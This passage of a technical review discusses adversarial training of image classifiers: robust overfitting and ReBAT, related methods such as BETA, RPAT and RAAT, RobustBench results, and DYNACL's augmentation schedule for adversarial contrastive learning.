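Most of the improvement comes from the small decay factor. With d = 1.3 and no extra term, robust overfitting almost disappears, and the best accuracy is within 0.4 points of ReBAT's. The extra term adds a little robustness at d = 1.5 but none at d = 1.3.

The extra term matters more when the learning rate falls further, but it does not prevent robust overfitting on its own. With d = 10, Wang and colleagues raised λ to 10 after the first cut and 60 after the second, and accuracy still fell by 1.58 points, from 50.56% to 48.98%, compared with six points without the term. Under gradual schedules, the term limited the fall to about 1.2 points (cosine) and 1.5 points (linear).

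The smaller decay also explains much of the loss in natural accuracy, since a trainer that cannot fit the attacks closely also learns less about unaltered images. Without the extra term, final natural accuracy was 85.38% at d = 4, 82.39% at d = 1.5 and 81.27% at d = 1.3.

Strengthening the attacker alone is less effective. In the runs with larger training budgets after the cut, even a budget of 14/255 left a fall of 1.75 points, and it lowered natural accuracy by almost ten points. On this evidence, weakening the trainer can prevent robust overfitting with a moderate trade-off, while strengthening the attacker only reduces it unless one accepts a large loss of natural accuracy.

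### Does ReBAT's success confirm the explanation?

ReBAT was based on the balance explanation, so its success gives that explanation some support. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of their earlier tests on models trained with ReBAT. Attacks on test images still had to add many features of the wrong class to succeed, and old training errors were not strongly linked to new test errors in the reverse direction. Both results would be expected if the false associations had not formed.

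But the most effective part of ReBAT, the small decay factor, nearly removes the learning-rate cut that triggers robust overfitting. Any explanation that starts from that cut predicts that this will work. In Xu and Zhang's curvature account, for instance, a learning rate of 0.067 keeps training out of regions where the curvature exceeds about 57, a much lower limit than after the usual cut. Weight averaging would then reduce random variation in the weights without letting them enter sharper regions. This would explain ReBAT's results without reference to non-robust features.

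The extra loss term is ambiguous too, because it acts as a soft label. Suppose the averaged copy gives an attacked picture of a car a 50% chance of being an automobile, 40% of being a truck and 10% of being anything else. The usual loss alone would push the model towards 100% for "automobile". With λ = 1 and the copy's prediction held fixed, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives about 78% to "automobile" and splits the remaining 22% between "truck" and the other classes in the copy's four-to-one ratio.

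Training therefore pushes the model less strongly to stop associating cars with trucks. But soft labels should help under both the shared-feature account and the memorization account, so the benefit of this term does not distinguish between them. Measuring the use of shared features during ReBAT training would help to separate the two accounts, as would replacing the copy's predictions with soft labels that give every wrong class the same probability.

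### Changing the attack in other ways

A single attack strength may not suit every class. Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and co-authors addressed this with CFA, presented at CVPR 2023. CFA sets the attack budget separately for each class, with larger budgets for classes the model already defends well and smaller ones for harder classes. This improved robustness both on average and for the weakest class. CFA is mainly aimed at fairness between classes, but Wang and colleagues cite it as concurrent evidence that larger budgets can reduce robust overfitting to some extent.

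BETA, a method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changes the attacker's objective. Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game because the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises. But raising this loss does not guarantee a wrong label, which is the attacker's actual aim. BETA's attacker instead maximises the negative margin, the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's score. The attack succeeds if this amount is positive. The trainer still minimises an ordinary loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

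In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, BETA showed no robust overfitting and was about as robust as earlier methods with early stopping. The BETA paper criticises most earlier remedies as heuristics that don't fix the flaw in the zero-sum formulation, and the same criticism applies to ReBAT, which keeps that formulation. The balance explanation can still account for BETA's results by treating it as a more effective attacker within the same budget. When used to test trained models, BETA gives robustness estimates similar to AutoAttack's. But if the attacker's goal is instead the real cause of robust overfitting, learning-rate decay only exposes a weakness that was there from the start.

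### Later comparisons with ReBAT

Two later papers, both with Yanyun Wang as first author, use ReBAT as a leading baseline and build on it. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports AutoAttack accuracy on PreActResNet-18 of 50.72% for ReBAT's best checkpoint and 50.70% for its final one. These figures, apparently from a rerun, are slightly lower than the original ones but confirm that ReBAT stays robust to the end of training. The paper describes a learning-rate decay factor of d = 2 rather than the original 1.5, which may explain part of the difference.

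Wang and Liu also found that, in an adversarially trained model, successful attacks change the model's raw scores less than unsuccessful ones do. They conclude that training already makes the model too insensitive to the attacker's changes to an image, and that the problem is where the model draws the boundary between classes. Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty that makes the scores change steadily between an original image and its attacked version.

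Adding RPAT to ReBAT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.00% at the best checkpoint, but only from 50.70% to 50.71% at the end of training. Natural accuracy rose more clearly, from 85.25% to 86.76% on WideResNet-34-10. With the stronger attacker of ReBAT++, ReBAT's final natural accuracy fell from 82.05% to 78.82%, while its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.70% to 51.09%. Wang and Liu advise against using the stronger attacker by default.

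In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the attack on training images that the model classified correctly but that lay very close to a class boundary. Robustness hardly changed, and natural accuracy improved as long as some perturbation remained. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. This suggests that raising the budget for every image, as ReBAT++ does, loses natural accuracy on images where it adds little robustness.

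Their method, RAAT, combines the weaker attack on these images with a penalty for inconsistent predictions on blends of differently augmented views. On PreActResNet-18, a version built on ReBAT's code reached 51.65% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.76% natural accuracy, compared with 50.72% and 82.09% for ReBAT. On CIFAR-100, it reached 28.08% under AutoAttack, compared with ReBAT's 27.60%. These results are from the best checkpoints, so they show higher peak robustness but not whether it lasts as training continues.

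### How robust are the best CIFAR-10 models?

All these differences are small compared with the effect of more training data. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench had 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy and 93.68% natural accuracy, making it about 19 points more robust than ReBAT on WideResNet-34-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained this model, a WideResNet-94-16, on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. It probably has about 365 million parameters, judging from two shallower versions with 267 and 316 million, whereas PreActResNet-18 has about 11 million.

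Two other results are higher under AutoAttack. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, reached 75.28%, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks it first. RobustBench places it second because a more specialised attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% for a large vision transformer trained with images generated by a diffusion model. The April leaderboard did not include this result.

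Extra data makes a large difference even for a small network. A PreActResNet-18 on the leaderboard reached 58.50% robust accuracy after training with 100 million synthetic images. This is about seven points above ReBAT's result on the same architecture, though ReBAT is not on the leaderboard. Without extra data, the best listed WideResNet-34-10 reached 58.04%, and an AWP model reached 56.17%, compared with 53.32% for AWP in the ReBAT experiments. Other differences in the training recipe can therefore matter more than the gap between ReBAT and competing methods.

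Large synthetic datasets also affect overfitting, because the model sees each image far less often and has less opportunity to memorize it. Wu and colleagues used the last checkpoint without early stopping. Training a smaller transformer for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. ReBAT is more relevant when such data is unavailable or too expensive to use.

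Even so, more data and computation may not be enough. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best model, and estimate that matching human performance by scaling current methods would take about 10³⁰. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. People in a small study also reached only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the attacks changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted.

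## Why do strong image augmentations both help and hurt robust training without labels?

Contrastive learning, a common way to train image models without labels, depends on strong augmentation to learn which images belong together. But strong augmentation makes the training images unlike the test images, so robustness learned on them carries over poorly to the test images. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, identified this conflict and proposed DYNACL, which starts with strong augmentation and gradually weakens it.

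### Contrastive learning and its adversarial version

Contrastive learning trains an encoder g, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The training algorithm makes two randomly altered views of each image. It then adjusts the encoder so that these two views get similar representations and views of different images get dissimilar ones. The usual loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NCE}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x),g(x^+))/\tau\big)}{\sum_m\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x),g(x_m^-))/\tau\big)}$$

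Here x and x⁺ are two views of one image, and each xₘ⁻ is a view of some other image. The function sim measures how similar two representations are, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

To classify images, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its representations, using labelled images. The resulting classifier can be accurate but has almost no robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), the standard contrastive method SimCLR classified 90.98% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 0.03% under a PGD attack.

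Without labels, an attacker cannot aim for a wrong class, so in adversarial contrastive learning it changes all the views, within the usual budget, to raise the contrastive loss. This pushes views of the same image apart and pulls views of different images together. Training then lowers the loss on the attacked views.

DYNACL builds on adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), a 2020 method that adds the ordinary and adversarial losses with equal weight. In ACL, unaltered and attacked images share most of the encoder but pass through separate normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The encoder therefore has a clean branch and an adversarial branch, and ACL keeps the adversarial one after training.

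Without labels, ACL reached 37.62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.23% for supervised adversarial training. In ordinary training on the same dataset, the accuracy gap between learning with and without labels is less than one point. Luo and colleagues suspected that augmentation explained the larger gap, because adversarial training with labels only flips images and shifts them slightly, while contrastive methods crop them heavily and change their colours.

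### The augmentation dilemma

Photographs of two different cats may have little in common pixel by pixel, and an encoder trained without labels has no direct signal that they belong together. Strong augmentation can link them, because a close crop of one cat's fur may look much like a close crop of the other's. The encoder has to match each crop to the rest of its own image, so both cats end up with similar representations. Weak augmentation rarely produces such overlaps, so the encoder learns less about what cats share.

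Strong augmentation hurts robustness in two ways. First, it makes training images differ from test images. Luo and colleagues measured this difference with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of data, and found it was six times as large with contrastive augmentation as with the augmentation used in supervised training.

Strong augmentation can also make images of different classes nearly identical. If an attacker can change every pixel value by 8/255, a classifier can resist every attack on two images of different classes only if they differ by more than 16/255 in at least one value. CIFAR-10 meets this condition with supervised augmentation, but contrastive augmentation reduces the smallest distance between classes almost to zero. For example, if a picture of a bird and a picture of a cat both contain a plain white area, a crop of either can be entirely white.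 The smallest distance describes only the closest pair, so it doesn't show how often such overlaps occur.

The researchers also proved an upper bound on test loss that grows with the distance between the augmented and original images. They conclude that a very large distance guarantees poor test performance, but an upper bound cannot show that, so the experiments are better evidence.

For these experiments they defined an augmentation strength s between 0 and 1. At s = 0 the images are only flipped at random, and at s = 1 they get the full contrastive augmentation, in which a crop may keep as little as 10% of the image. Lowering s from 1 improved robustness but reduced natural accuracy. A fixed strength of 0.5 was roughly the best compromise, but it reached only 41.79% robust accuracy.

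### How DYNACL works

DYNACL changes the strength during training, so that the encoder first learns useful representations and later becomes robust on images that resemble the test set. With T epochs in total and a step every K epochs, the strength at epoch t is

$$s(t)=1-\left\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\cdot\frac{K}{T}$$

The method also shifts weight from the ordinary loss to the adversarial one as the augmentation gets weaker:

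$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\big(1-w(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\big(1+w(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\qquad w(t)=\lambda\big(1-s(t)\big)$$

Luo and colleagues used T = 1,000, K = 50 and λ = 2/3. By epoch 500, ten steps have passed, so s = 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and w = 1/3. The clean loss then has weight 2/3 and the adversarial loss 4/3.

| Epoch | Strength s | Smallest crop (share of image) | Clean-loss weight | Adversarial-loss weight |
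|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

An extended version, DYNACL++, adds a short stage after this training to help the network tell classes apart, since contrastive learning teaches the encoder to tell individual images apart. DYNACL++ clusters the training images by their representations in the clean branch and uses the cluster numbers as labels ("pseudo-labels") in place of true ones. It trains a linear classifier on these for ten epochs with the adversarial branch frozen, and then trains the whole network adversarially for 25 epochs.

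### Results

The table shows AutoAttack / natural accuracy, in per cent, with a ResNet-18 encoder. For the methods without labels, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on unaltered images. The STL-10 dataset has many unlabelled images and few labelled ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 / 84.35 | 23.27 / 58.98 | 29.21 / 49.38 |
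| ACL | 37.62 / 79.32 | 15.68 / 45.34 | 33.24 / 71.21 |
| DYNACL | 45.04 / 77.41 | 19.25 / 45.73 | 46.59 / 69.67 |
| DYNACL++ | 46.46 / 79.81 | 20.05 / 52.26 | 47.21 / 70.93 |

DYNACL is clearly more robust than ACL on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, adding only the pseudo-label stage to ACL raised robust accuracy to 43.24%, while adding only the changing schedule raised it to 45.04%. Using both gave 46.46%, so the two gains partly overlap.

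The schedule also changes the loss weights, so the gain from augmentation alone is harder to estimate. When the weights were kept equal but the augmentation was still weakened, DYNACL++ reached 44.81%, only about 1.6 points above ACL with the pseudo-label stage. But in another comparison, DYNACL++ with a constant schedule reached just 40.76%, which suggests a larger effect. The end of the schedule matters less, since robust accuracy was still 45.89% when the weakening stopped at s = 0.3.

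DYNACL took 29.4 hours to train on one graphics card, DYNACL++ took 30.3 hours, and ACL took 32.7 hours. Both DYNACL versions were slightly faster than ACL because of a separate change, which avoids computing gradients for one of the two views.

The method is most useful when labels are scarce. With labels for only 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, DYNACL++ reached 46.95% under AutoAttack and 76.77% natural accuracy. (The table's figure of 46.46% is from a different fine-tuning procedure.) Under the weaker PGD-20 attack it reached 51.30%, far above the 30.46% of UAT++, an earlier method for partly labelled data. ACL came close to DYNACL++, with 45.65% under AutoAttack, so most of the advantage over UAT++ comes from adversarial contrastive learning in general.

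### Does DYNACL++ beat supervised training?

Luo and colleagues describe DYNACL++ as the first label-free method to outperform supervised adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy is higher by 0.23 percentage points, or 23 test images, which is less than the sampling error. Its natural accuracy there is 4.5 points lower, and on CIFAR-100 it is behind on both measures.

The supervised baseline for DYNACL++ is plain adversarial training, which is not the strongest supervised method. On a similar network, even plain adversarial training reached 47.51% with early stopping, and ReBAT finished at 51.22%. A fairer conclusion is that DYNACL++ roughly matches a plain supervised baseline on CIFAR-10. It leads by a large margin on STL-10, probably because the supervised method had so few labelled images to learn from.

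When labels are plentiful, DYNACL can also serve as a starting point for supervised training. After adversarial training of the whole network with labels, it reached 50.54%, compared with 49.46% for ACL and 48.96% for the supervised baseline. Choosing DYNACL over ACL matters much less in this setting, probably because the labels supply much of what the encoder had missed.

### Why is there no robust overfitting?

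DYNACL's test robustness kept rising over 2,000 epochs, while supervised adversarial training began to overfit after about epoch 100 and its robustness eventually fell by 12%. Luo and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Weakening the augmentation cannot be the reason, because plain ACL's robustness also rose throughout training. Luo and colleagues found that the loss is flatter around DYNACL++'s weights than around ACL's, but this doesn't explain the result either, since neither method overfits.

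The result shows that a falling learning rate is not enough to cause robust overfitting, since ACL, DYNACL and the supervised method all lowered it gradually in this comparison and only the supervised method overfitted. This is compatible with the false-memorization account, in which the trainer links the attacker's features to a fixed label, because contrastive learning has no such labels. Another possibility is that strong augmentation prevents memorization by giving the encoder a different version of each image every time. Continuing training for several hundred epochs with very weak augmentation could test this. DYNACL spends only its last 50 epochs at s = 0.05, which may be too short for overfitting to appear.

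In supervised training, labels already show which images belong together, so stronger augmentation is optional and mainly helps by making memorization harder. CutMix helped ReBAT in this way. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports another example on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. With the RoBal method, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 16.78% at the best checkpoint to 14.73% at the last one. With AutoAugment, a set of strong image changes, it fell only from 17.05% to 16.30%.

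But strong augmentation does not always help supervised training. When Luo and colleagues used contrastive augmentation with labels, performance got worse as the augmentation got stronger. The mismatch between augmented images and test images hurts performance with or without labels, and the kind of augmentation matters as well as its strength.

### Later work

Researchers have since tested DYNACL on other tasks and larger networks. In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a penalty that makes the comparison between an image and its attacked version depend less on how the image was augmented. On CIFAR-10, this raised DYNACL++'s accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.46% to 46.99%, and its accuracy on unattacked images from 79.81% to 81.80%.

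Xu and colleagues also found a possible drawback to weakening the augmentation. On CIFAR-10 images with mild everyday corruptions such as noise or blur, a linear classifier on ACL's encoder reached 76.57% accuracy, compared with 73.92% for DYNACL. They suggest that weak augmentation late in training makes DYNACL overfit to the CIFAR-10 images. However, ACL led by about as much on unaltered images in their tests (78.27% against 75.39%), so DYNACL may just be less accurate overall. The two were almost equal on the most severe corruptions.

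DYNACL++ does not seem to benefit from a larger network. Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, ran its official code on WideResNet-34-10 and got 45.50% under AutoAttack, about a point less than on the much smaller ResNet-18. ProFeAT reached 51.95% on the large network, slightly above the 51.59% of supervised training with TRADES. It trains an ordinary contrastive model as a teacher, then trains a robust student to match it while resisting attacks. The student gets strongly augmented images and the teacher weakly augmented ones, which adds variety to the training images while keeping the teacher's outputs reliable.

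*3SAT*, presented by Fang, He and colleagues in 2025, took the separation further. It uses strong augmentation only for the ordinary contrastive-style loss, and it attacks the original images. The weight of the adversarial loss starts at zero and rises during training, because training collapsed without this schedule. With a frozen encoder and a linear classifier, 3SAT reached 49.73% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.14% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above DYNACL on both. It trained in 14.28 hours, about half the time DYNACL took, because it computes one attack per image instead of two.

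This supports the idea that augmented images are a poor basis for robustness, but 3SAT also dropped the separate normalization layers. A version that kept them reached only 38.42% through its adversarial branch, less than DYNACL, so attacking the original images alone does not explain the improvement.

Fang and colleagues emphasize a higher figure, 66.79%, which they obtained after adversarially training the whole network with labels. This figure is comparable to DYNACL's 50.54%, not its 45.04%. A score of 66.79% is surprisingly high for a ResNet-18 without extra data, since a similar network on RobustBench reached 58.50% after training on 100 million synthetic images.

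Other researchers have changed the attack instead of the augmentation. In *ASTrA*, Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the attack settings for each image as training progresses. They report state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and resistance to robust overfitting.

### Why can robust models generate images?

Adversarially trained classifiers can also produce realistic images if one starts from noise and repeatedly changes it to raise the score of a class. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, explained this with a theory that covers training with and without labels. An energy-based model gives every possible input a score and treats inputs with higher scores as more probable. For an image x and label y, the model is

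$$p_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\exp\big(f_\theta(x,y)\big)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where f is the classifier's score for that label and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To fit such a model to data, the trainer raises the scores of real examples and lowers the scores of examples drawn from the model itself.

In adversarial training, part of each PGD step moves the image towards inputs to which the model assigns high probability, so attacked images can stand in for samples from the model. These samples are biased because the attack stays close to a real image and moves it away from its correct label. Ordinary training uses only real images, which would explain why ordinary classifiers generate poor images.

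Without labels, a second view of the image replaces the label, and the score is the similarity between the two views' representations. The same argument then applies to attacks on the contrastive loss. Earlier researchers had used these attacks mainly because they worked.

The theory also led to a new way of generating images from robust encoders trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, the method's Inception score, which rewards varied and recognizable images, was 9.61, close to the 9.80 of a robust classifier trained with labels. But its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, was 40.25, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, an early diffusion model. The images looked realistic overall but had visible flaws in their details.
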